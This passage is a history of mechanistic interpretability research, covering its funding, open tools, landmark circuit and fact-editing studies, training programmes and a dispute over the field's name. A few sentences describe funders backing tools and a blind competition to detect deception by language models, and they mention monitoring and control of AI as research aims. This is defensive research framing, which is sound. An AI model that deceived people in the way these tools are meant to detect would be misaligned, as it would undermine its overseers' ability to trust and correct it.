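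Other universities received similar amounts. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* lists $1 million for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who planned to study how far language models form internal models of the user and of themselves. Good Ventures also lists $743,500 for research led by Christopher Potts at Stanford. In September 2024, Open Philanthropy gave Atticus Geiger's Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group $737,000 for two years of research, free course materials on mechanistic interpretability and a mentorship programme. Training courses for AI safety engineers also received money.

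Individuals and small organisations received less. Open Philanthropy gave $70,000 for independent research to Neel Nanda, who previously worked on Anthropic's interpretability team and now leads Google DeepMind's. Mainly on the advice of an outside expert, it also gave Leap Labs $230,000 for interpretability methods that work on any kind of model. Such methods differ greatly from tracing circuits, so a grant with "interpretability" in its title may not fund mechanistic work. Smaller funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund also support individual researchers.

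Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, received far more than any of these. Its first general grant, $9.42 million, came in November 2021, a month after the call. Longterm Wiki's *General Support* lists two more, $10.7 million in August 2022 and $5.3 million in June 2023. The three grants total $25.4 million. Redwood did some interpretability research in these years, but it could spend general support on anything, and the grant descriptions don't show how much went to each subject.

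### A shared laboratory for large models

Academics also lacked computers large enough for the models they wanted to study. In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project led by Bau. NSF said that large language models often have more than 100 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take up 200 gigabytes, so a laboratory needs several expensive graphics processors just to load it.

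NDIF keeps models with public weights running on shared machines and gives researchers access to every step of their computation. Commercial chatbots, as NDIF points out, let users send inputs and receive outputs but not observe or alter the computation in between.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the software. A researcher might want to know how silencing one attention head in a middle layer affects a model's next word. On an ordinary computer, they write a short program that runs a prompt, sets that head's output to zero and returns the new scores. NNsight, the project's software library, records these steps as a graph of operations instead of running them immediately. It sends the graph to NDIF, which applies the operations inside a model that is already loaded and returns the result. Many people can share one copy of the model, so nobody has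 to reserve processors.

NSF is funding the project in stages, with $1,609,400 committed at the start and a total of $6,191,643 by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. That total is below $9 million, but the project runs until April 2028, so the difference doesn't imply a cut. The plan also includes training, developed with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

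NDIF lists 32 papers that used the service. This is a reasonable early result for a shared facility, though the count doesn't show how many of the papers depended on it. NDIF helps academics work with large models, but not with the strongest commercial ones, whose weights are secret.

NSF also ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. In October 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million for it (NSF, 2023). Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million to pass on through the programme, so universities could receive money from the same private donors through a public agency. NSF wanted engineers to be able to ensure with high confidence that learning-enabled systems were safe. Interpretability might contribute to this, but the programme was not specifically for it. NSF has since archived the call.

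### Funders begin to ask for practical results

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research, with grants from $50,000 to $5 million. Seven of the 21 research areas concerned model transparency, but Open Philanthropy did not divide the budget by area.

Open Philanthropy wrote in the call that real-world applications of interpretability had been limited, with few cases in which it did better than "black-box" methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The only one of the seven areas that Open Philanthropy marked as a favourite was using a model's internals for realistic tasks, such as changing its behaviour or finding inputs that make it misbehave. The accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), required applicants in this area to compare their methods with the strongest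 black-box alternatives. Open Philanthropy warned in the guide that current techniques probably could not achieve many of the goals, and offered to fund research into why they fail.

Applicants who wanted to look for features had to explain which weakness of sparse autoencoders they would address. Open Philanthropy called these tools a significant breakthrough in its guide, but it preferred substantially different ideas because so many people were already improving them. It still wanted people to pursue Olah's original aim of complete reverse engineering in small artificial networks, partly to provide test cases for new methods. For large models, however, applicants could no longer rely on a plausible path to full understanding.

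In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offered universities and non-profits between $300,000 and $1 million per project for tools that detect or prevent deception by language models. It defined deception as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best, which is close to Olah's suggestion in 2021. The tools had to outperform methods that don't use the model's weights. The foundation ruled out work on better sparse autoencoders unless researchers also tested whether the improvement helped to monitor or steer a model.

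Schmidt Sciences also planned a competition in which one set of teams would try to find deceptive behaviour without knowing what it was. This would test the ability to find unexpected faults, which is the main advantage circuits researchers claim their methods have over probes. Schmidt Sciences regarded probes as the best current method for detecting deception.

Eric Schmidt, like Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic's first funding round, so some of the money for research outside the companies came from people with a financial interest in one of them. Their choice of projects therefore deserves attention, but their recent calls for proposals include practical tests that the early circuits work never had to pass.

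Governments mostly fund interpretability as one part of a wider safety programme. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started its Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million. In February 2026 the UK government announced that the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and awarded grants to the first 60 projects, in eight countries. AISI also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists interpretability alongside subjects such as cryptography, economic theory and cognitive science, so only part of the £27 million is for interpretability.

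DARPA (the US Defense Department's research agency) and NSF set up AI Forge in 2026 to fund university research for national security. The program covers three subjects from the government's AI Action Plan: interpretability, control of AI systems, and robustness against inputs designed to fool them (DARPA, 2026). Granted AI reported that projects would probably receive $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request for information. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

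### The grants beside one company team

The table lists the main grants and programmes. Sums for broad programmes include a great deal of other research.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Distill Prize | $25,000 | Clear explanations of machine learning |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Seven PhD students, including Fong | About $1,245,000 over five years | AI fellowships |
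| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Redwood Research | $9,420,000 | General support |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Successful applicants to the 2021 call | $14,459,002, later $15,700,072 | Alignment research, including interpretability |
| August 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Redwood Research | $10,700,000 over 18 months | General support |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Northeastern (Bau) | $562,128 over two years | Interpreting language models |
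| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Redwood Research | $5,300,000 | General support |
| September 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Northeastern (Marks) | $116,072 | Postdoctoral position |
| October 2023 | NSF, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects | $10.9 million | Safety research |
| January 2024 | Good Ventures, through Open Philanthropy | Harvard (Wattenberg and Viégas) | $1,000,000 over two years | Interpretability, controllability and safety |
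| May 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Northeastern (Bau) | $1,095,017 over two years | Interpreting language models |
| May 2024 | NSF | Northeastern (Bau) | $9 million | National Deep Inference Fabric |
| September 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Geiger's group | $737,000 over two years | Research, course materials, mentorship |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Applicants in 21 research areas | About $40 million planned | Technical safety research |
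| February 2026 | UK government and partners | Alignment Project, first 60 projects and later rounds | £27 million available | Alignment research |
| 2026 | Schmidt Sciences | Universities and non-profits | $300,000 to $1 million per project | Detecting and preventing deception |
| Date not given | Good Ventures, through Open Philanthropy | Stanford (Potts) | $743,500 | Interpretability |
| Date not given | Open Philanthropy | Nanda | $70,000 | Independent interpretability research |
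| Date not given | Open Philanthropy | Leap Labs | $230,000 | Interpretability for any kind of model |

Companies rarely publish what a single research team costs, so a comparison has to rely on assumptions. If a company's interpretability team has 20 people, and each costs $500,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, the team costs $10 million a year, excluding computing and company shares.

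The Open Philanthropy grants in the table that name interpretability, or fund a post in it, total about $4.6 million. The estimated $3.5 million from the 2022 awards brings this to about $8 million. If the undated grants belong to the same period, Open Philanthropy awarded this money over roughly two and a half years, at a little over $3 million a year. This would pay for six or seven people on the company team. Even if each employee cost half as much, the team would still cost more per year than all these grants.

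The biggest uncertainty is how much of its $25.4 million Redwood spent on interpretability. If it spent half, the total rises to almost $21 million, or about $7 million a year from late 2021 to late 2024. This is much closer to the cost of the imaginary team, but still below it.

However, grants support more people per dollar. If the $116,072 for Marks's position covered one year, the company team's annual budget would pay for about 86 such positions. A few million dollars could therefore support a fair number of academics, though they earned much less than they might have at a company.

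Computing probably widened the gap. The $9 million for NDIF is more than the estimated $8 million in philanthropic grants, but it has to last four years and serve researchers across the country. Anthropic's computing cluster already cost tens of millions of dollars a year in 2021, though the company used it mostly to train models.

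## Open tools, training programmes and lists of open problems, 2022 to 2026

From 2022 it became much easier to start interpretability research without a grant or a job at an AI company. Much of this was due to Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic's interpretability team to work independently. By the time he was interviewed on the AXRP podcast in early 2023, he was about to join DeepMind and was producing resources to help the field grow, including a software library and a long list of research problems. Around the same time, two studies of small models gave newcomers examples of finished results.

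### TransformerLens

TransformerLens, Nanda's free library, makes it easy to examine a language model's intermediate calculations, while the usual software for running a model is designed to return its predictions. A user can load a model such as GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with public weights, in one line of code. As the model processes a sentence, the library can save every activation, including how much attention each head gives to each earlier word.

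The user can also change an activation while the model runs by attaching a short function, called a hook, to a named point in the model. When the computation reaches that point, the library applies the function and passes the result to the later layers. For example, a hook can turn off one attention head. NNsight later let users do this on much larger models.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it runs on an ordinary computer. Nanda also trained 12 much smaller models, with one to four layers, and included them in the library.

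### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The five researchers, all affiliated with Redwood Research, generated many such sentences from 15 templates. GPT-2 small assigned the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

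A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that do roughly this:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They look back to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
- Previous token heads record at each word which word came before it.
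- Induction heads use those records to detect the repeated name by a second route. Here they mainly pass on a position instead of predicting the next word.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) act at the final "to". They use the information about the repeated name to steer the next group away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads do the opposite and lower the score of the name they attend to. The team guessed that this makes the model less overconfident when it is wrong.
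- Backup name mover heads mostly take over only if a researcher disables the regular name movers.

The team found the heads with a method it called path patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. The first run used the original sentence, and the second used a version with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. The team inserted one head's activation from the second run into the first, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen target, such as the output. It then measured the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". If this difference fell, the head had been giving the target useful information. The team started at the output and found the three name mover heads, then the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input.

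When the team disabled all three name movers, the preference for "Mary" surprisingly fell by only 5%, because backup heads did the copying instead. A small change after removing a part is therefore weak evidence that the part does nothing.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether their 26 heads fully explained the model's behaviour. They first replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages. The model's average preference for the correct name fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, or 87% of its original value. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer, within 0.1 of the full model, so this test can't show that a circuit is complete.

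In a harder test, the team removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. They did when heads were removed at random or one group at a time. But when the team searched for the set of heads whose removal caused the most disagreement, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original preference. The circuit failed this test, and the smaller circuit did about as badly. A last check showed that every head in the circuit contributes, though some by as little as 1%.

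The explanation also implied that if the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence and 0.4% with one about John instead. The team acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit. It also had not explained the layers of ordinary neurons, although the model could not do the task when the team disabled all but the first of them.

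The study gave newcomers a clear task, a method and a set of checks, and its code was public. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly so that its findings can be compared with the known circuit. But the circuit is now so familiar that an AI agent asked to discover it may simply remember it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the main groups of heads, though it wrongly credits the study to Anthropic.

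### Addition on a circle

The second study explained a much larger share of a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 wraps around like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7 (120 − 113).

The network turns each number into an angle on a circle. To add two numbers, it combines their angles, and because a full turn leads back to the start, the subtraction of 113 happens automatically. Multiplying sines and cosines is enough to do this. If x and y are the two angles, then:

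cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network then gives each possible answer c a score of approximately:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and k is the number of times the angle goes round the circle as a number increases from 0 to 113. The network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each with its own constant weight α.

Suppose all five constants equal 1. The correct answer to 100 + 20 is 7, which makes a + b − c equal to 113, so every cosine is 1 and the score is 5. One value of k would not distinguish the answers reliably. With k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. But with k = 35 it scores −0.99, and its total over all five values is only about 1.4.

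Nanda and colleagues found this method by noticing that the network's weights and activations rise and fall in regular waves. They checked it by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the error much larger, while removing everything except those frequencies reduced it by 70%. This is strong evidence, because the second test would have increased the error if the explanation had left out something important.

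The study also helped to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. The network was trained on 30% of all possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered these perfectly, but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data. The researchers tracked the circular method's development by measuring how well the five frequencies worked on their own. The method began to form after about 1,400 passes, but the network's answers to new pairs improved suddenly only much later, as it shed its memorised answers. Training penalised large weights, and the circular method needed less weight than memorisation.

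Safety researchers would like to see dangerous abilities forming in this way before they affect a model's behaviour. But Nanda and colleagues could track this method only because they already knew what the finished network did, and they could not predict when the improvement would come.

Nanda, Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith worked on the study as independent researchers, with two co-authors at the University of California, Berkeley. But Nanda wrote that the work would never have happened without the mentorship he had received at Anthropic, above all from Olah.

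Small networks of this kind gave newcomers many problems to study. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical operations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits even for addition, so not all networks add by the circle method. Multiplication seemed messier until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that researchers had analysed it with the wrong mathematical tool. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one base number, so a network can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. When the analysis accounted for this, the same kind of simple wave pattern appeared.

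### Two hundred open problems

In late 2022 Nanda published "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a series of posts for people who didn't know where to start. He graded each problem by difficulty and starred the ones that excited him most.

| Grade | Nanda's rough guide |
|---|---|
| A | A good beginner's problem, taking a few days to two weeks after some basic training |
| B | Within a beginner's reach, but likely to take at least several weeks |
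| C | Harder or vaguer, perhaps a two- to three-month internship project |
| D | Ambitious, with only a rough idea of how to proceed |

The problems included work on language models, image models, game-playing systems and superposition. Some followed directly from the two studies, such as whether other kinds of head have backups and whether a network that adds five-digit numbers also uses circles. Jay Bailey put the problems into a shared table, described in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, so that people could sort them by difficulty and find collaborators. *Understanding neurons*, a version of the table, includes a beginner's problem about finding the smaller of two whole numbers.

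Nanda argued for studying small models because circuits found in them may recur in large ones, as induction heads did, and because they are a good place to learn how to reverse-engineer a network. He admitted that some techniques work less well on larger models, but thought the lessons carried over often enough to justify the effort. He also warned that he had picked problems where progress would be easiest and left out many important but less concrete ones.

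A list of problems and a software library did not always give readers enough guidance to start. One reader loaded a one-layer model and felt lost because, unlike the tutorial on indirect objects, it did not come with a precise task. Nanda suggested browsing examples of text that activate the model's neurons until something seemed interesting. By July 2024 he no longer recommended the list as a reliable source of problems, partly because it did not mention sparse autoencoders.

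### Courses and mentors

Callum McDougall founded ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a course in London that teaches people to program and study neural networks. Its second run, in 2023, already included mechanistic interpretability. The course now lasts five weeks. In the week on transformers and interpretability, participants use TransformerLens, look for induction heads, reproduce the indirect object results and try newer tools such as sparse autoencoders. Other weeks cover reinforcement learning and ways of testing language models. The course had 27 participants in autumn 2025 and 29 in January and February 2026, and 26 people finished the May and June 2026 run.

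Other programmes offered a quicker start. Redwood Research ran REMIX, a short research programme in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23, where newcomers studied the mechanisms behind the behaviour of small language models. Apart Research organised interpretability hackathons, where teams tried to get a first result in a weekend.

MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs people who are ready to do research with experienced mentors. Its fifth cohort had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. MATS found that 52% of that cohort's final presentations featured interpretability, though this includes work that was not mechanistic. By summer 2026 a cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of applicants rose from 878 for cohort 7 to 2,210 for cohort 10, according to *Cross-cohort validation & discovery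 (7.0–10.0)*.

Most of the people Nanda mentors come to him through MATS. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin said that Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years and that he thought seven of them were doing important work at leading AI companies. Nanda has only an undergraduate degree. He attributed his rise mostly to luck and good timing, because someone who joins a small, fast-growing field can quickly become one of its most experienced members.

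### Good teaching or good applicants?

Many alumni of these programmes have gone on to work in AI safety. MATS reported in 2026 that 80% of those who finished before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the field. ARENA alumni have joined MATS, Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. But the programmes accept a small share of applicants, and many of those accepted might have found such work anyway.

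ARENA's summer 2026 course received 571 applications, and only 27 people started. Of the 26 who finished, 12 had or were pursuing a doctorate and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. Six had full-time jobs in the field lined up by the end, but their offers had all come before the course began. Participants made two job applications as a direct result of the course or its shared office.

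The evidence that participants learned something is better. They rated their skill in mechanistic interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 6.4 after it, and estimated that learning all the material alone would have taken almost ten weeks. These are their own estimates, but five weeks of full-time teaching very likely taught them something. One participant said that the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

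For MATS, most of the evidence also comes from alumni. In a 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and 8% said the programme had made theirs much better. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has said that the organisation almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. Not all alumni stayed in safety research, though, and MATS counted three who described their work as advancing AI capabilities, two of them on Anthropic's pretraining team.

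In a later survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with useful contacts and 21 with a mentor's reference. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which reports these answers, warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. The answers suggest that part of what MATS does is help employers recognise people who were already able, which is useful but different from training new researchers.

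A better test would compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out. The two groups are probably similar, because applications predict performance poorly. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) estimates that applications explain at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. If the people who got in did much better several years later, the programme would deserve much of the credit, a conclusion that before-and-after surveys can't support.

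### The list of 2025

By 2025 some of the newcomers were helping to set the field's agenda. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) presented a new list by more than two dozen researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Apollo Research and several other organisations. Nanda was a co-author, as was Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the indirect object study at Redwood and was now at Google DeepMind. Bilal Chughtai had led *A Toy Model of Universality*, which MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists among that group's results. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Laboratories, another co-author, had been in the same MATS group.

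Nanda had written his list largely by himself, choosing questions that one person could try to answer with a small model. The 2025 list is a research review that appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. Its questions include whether the field's basic methods divide networks into the right parts, how researchers can check their explanations, and how to use the results for practical tasks such as monitoring AI systems. It also covers questions of policy and society. Few of these make a good two-week project, so a beginner in 2025 had a less obvious first problem than one in 2022, despite having better tools.

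### Too many people on one approach

Some people in AI safety worried that easy entry had drawn too many newcomers into interpretability. A beginner could get a result from a small model within weeks, while many other safety problems had no tutorial and no obvious first step. Newcomers may then have copied the methods they had learned. The 52% of MATS presentations fits this concern, as does Open Philanthropy's remark in 2025 that many people were already improving sparse autoencoders.

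One reply is that the field was tiny in 2022, and even a large share of a class of 63 was a small number of people. Another is that much of the training is useful outside interpretability. ARENA spends most of its time on other subjects, and by 2026 MATS also had tracks in policy, governance and computing infrastructure. Some of those who began with a small model might otherwise never have worked on AI safety.

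These replies answer the complaint about numbers better than the one about copying. A course that teaches every class the same few circuits makes it easy to produce more studies of the same kind, whether or not those are the most useful. Nanda stopped recommending his own list, which suggests he saw how quickly a good set of starter problems can go out of date.

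## University groups, conference workshops and the dispute over the name, 2017 to 2026

Saphra and Wiegreffe observe in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that popular guides for newcomers often begin their reading lists on language models in 2021 or 2022. By then university researchers had been studying the insides of networks for at least five years. They had their own methods and workshops, and some were annoyed when newcomers presented similar ideas as new.

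### Scoring neurons at MIT

While Chris Olah's group at Google judged neurons by looking at pictures, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, gave them a score. The five researchers, all at MIT, put together a collection of images in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, a program finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds only 0.5% of the time, and marks every image region above that level. It then compares these regions with the ones that people labelled, for example, "lamp":

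score = area in both ÷ area in either

A neuron counts as a lamp detector if lamps are its best match and the score is above 0.04, which is a lenient standard. If a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,000 pixels, and 100 pixels are in both, the score is 100/1,900, or about 0.053. The neuron passes even though 90% of what it marks isn't a lamp. Bau and colleagues reported that changing the threshold altered the number of detectors but not how networks ranked against each other. They also asked people to check the labels for neurons in AlexNet that earlier raters had found interpretable. In the last of the five layers tested, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels.

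The most important experiment tested whether single neurons are more interpretable than random mixtures of neurons. An earlier study had found no difference. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons in one AlexNet layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that later layers could exactly undo. The network could therefore classify images as well as before, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This measurement gave good support for studying networks neuron by neuron, as the circuits group went on to do, without relying on someone's impression of a picture.

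Like a probe, the method can find only concepts that someone has already labelled, and it doesn't explain how the weights produce a detector. But it works on any image classifier, and the group applied it to several, including InceptionV1. The work had ordinary academic funding. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up, acknowledges support from DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the US Navy's research office and several companies.

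### Language researchers open the black box

By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had published analyses of grammar inside neural networks. In October 2018 three of them organised BlackboxNLP, a workshop at a major NLP conference. It received 75 submissions, and more than 600 conference attendees signed up (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*). In December 2018, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) surveyed this kind of research and traced some of it back to before the revival of deep learning.

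The workshop's best paper studied how a language model tracks whether a subject is singular or plural to choose the right verb form. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to read this from the model's activations. When they adjusted the activations to make the probe more likely to be correct, the model's own predictions improved. This was much better evidence that the model uses the information than a probe's accuracy alone. The paper appeared more than a year before *Zoom In*.

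In another paper at the workshop, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman reported a problem with probes, which could identify parts of speech quite accurately even from a network with random weights. Such a network had learned nothing, so the probe was probably doing the learning itself. By 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, had given interpretability its own track at its annual meeting.

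### Copying activations between runs

Also in 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to study gender bias in language models. This statistical method estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step, such as how much of a drug's effect on heart attacks comes from lowering blood pressure. In a neural network, the input is the cause, the output is the effect, and any neuron or attention head can be the intermediate step. Researchers can measure that component's share of the effect directly by copying its activation from one run into another, a technique now called activation patching. Atticus Geiger and colleagues published a similar technique that year. The path patching in the indirect object study is a refined version of activation patching.

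Geiger and colleagues developed their version into a theory called causal abstraction, which sets out when a simple description of a network faithfully summarizes what it does. Suppose the claim is that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two, storing the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adding the third. The researcher runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6, saves the activations of that group, which should stand for 9, and inserts them while the network runs on 1 + 2 + 3. If the claim is right, the network should output 12, because it adds 3 to 9. If it still outputs 6, the claim is wrong. A good explanation has to predict the results of many such swaps.

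### Tracing a fact through GPT

The best-known use of activation patching is probably causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed to find where a language model stores facts. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and ran it three times for each fact:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and should predict "Seattle". The program saves every activation.
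2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", before they enter the first layer. The model loses some information about the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the program puts back the saved activations at one word and one layer. The later layers then continue from there without further interference.

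The indirect effect of the restored activations is:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

For example, if the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 90% to 1%, and restoring one layer at one word raises it to 41%, the indirect effect is 40 percentage points. Repeating the third run for every word and layer shows where the model carries the fact.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the model's state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, regained 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Meng and colleagues had not expected this early effect, though they had expected strong effects at the end of the sentence, just before the prediction. The early effect came mostly from layers of ordinary neurons. Restoring their output at that token regained up to 6.6 points on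 average, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that neurons in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once its name is complete, and that attention heads later copy the information to the end of the sentence.

To test this, they tried to change a fact the model had learned. They treated one layer as a lookup table, with the activations for "Space Needle" as the key and the layer's output as the entry. Their editing method, ROME, alters the layer's weights so that this key gives an entry leading to "Paris", while disturbing other entries as little as possible. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Simply retraining one layer on the new fact did almost as well, at 99.6%, but Meng and colleagues claimed that ROME had an advantage because its edits carried over to rephrased questions without spreading to other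 subjects.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

The successful edits seemed to confirm the tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the tracing and editing results agreed for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and used ROME to edit each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is strongest.

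Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Results were much the same with other editing methods, models and datasets.

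One reason for caution is that ROME almost always worked. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But because edits worked at almost any layer, a successful edit also can't confirm that a fact was stored in a particular one. Meng and colleagues had guessed that any of the middle layers could store any fact, which would partly explain this, but edits also worked well outside the middle layers.

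Hase and colleagues still considered tracing a reasonable way to find where a model carries information. A plausible explanation for their result is that a change later in the model can override a fact regardless of where the model first looked it up. The result matters beyond facts because many researchers test an explanation by editing the part of the model it identifies. They also need to check whether editing other parts works equally well.

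### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and the Circuits thread brought it into public use in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four things that people have since meant by it:

- In the narrow technical sense, it is research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network which explain how an input leads to an output.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals.
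- In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces. This community grew out of the circuits work and AI safety circles.
- In the broad cultural sense, it is all interpretability research, especially on language models.

A probe that detects nouns is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow technical sense, because it shows no causal effect. Whether it is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on who trained it. Some researchers want a stricter technical definition, which would require a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads, one of the field's most famous discoveries, would not meet that standard on their own because they account for only part of the path.

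The label "mechanistic" became confusing when applied to the work of Meng and colleagues. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda classified activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to their paper, but he classified ROME, from the same paper, as not mechanistic. Vig and Geiger had already patched activations in 2020.

### The complaint about credit

Language researchers complained mostly on social media in 2023 and 2024. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP and a co-author of the causal tracing paper, wrote that one paper ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Others objected that particular findings were not new, or that people who studied language models did not read ACL conference papers.

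Saphra and Wiegreffe think this split was an accident of history. When Olah chose the word, machine learning mostly meant image recognition, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. They write that the circuits approach was "crucial and novel" within that field. But language researchers had mainly used other methods, such as probes, attention patterns and experiments on single neurons. When the circuits group moved to language models in 2021, it entered a field that already had similar aims and many of the same tools.

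Olah's answer largely agrees with this account. He says that many colleagues at Google Brain deeply distrusted saliency maps, and that one senior colleague told him all interpretability was worthless. He wanted a name that would make such people take a second look. He also used the name to describe his team's goal at OpenAI, working out how weights correspond to algorithms, and he says it has since become an umbrella term. Nanda defended the distinction on other grounds, writing in his guide that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" because of its culture, its taste in research problems and its standards for what to believe.

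Olah's explanation is convincing for images, but it doesn't explain why researchers who later worked on language cited so little of the existing literature. A difference in taste doesn't justify leaving out earlier results. Still, findings made with an existing method can be new. Language researchers had already described what individual attention heads do, but the account of induction heads explained how two heads in different layers work together, and Saphra and Wiegreffe accept this as an advance. The complaint is so far stronger about methods than about discoveries. Saphra and Wiegreffe also come from the language side, and most of their evidence for the quarrel is a selection of posts by people on that side.

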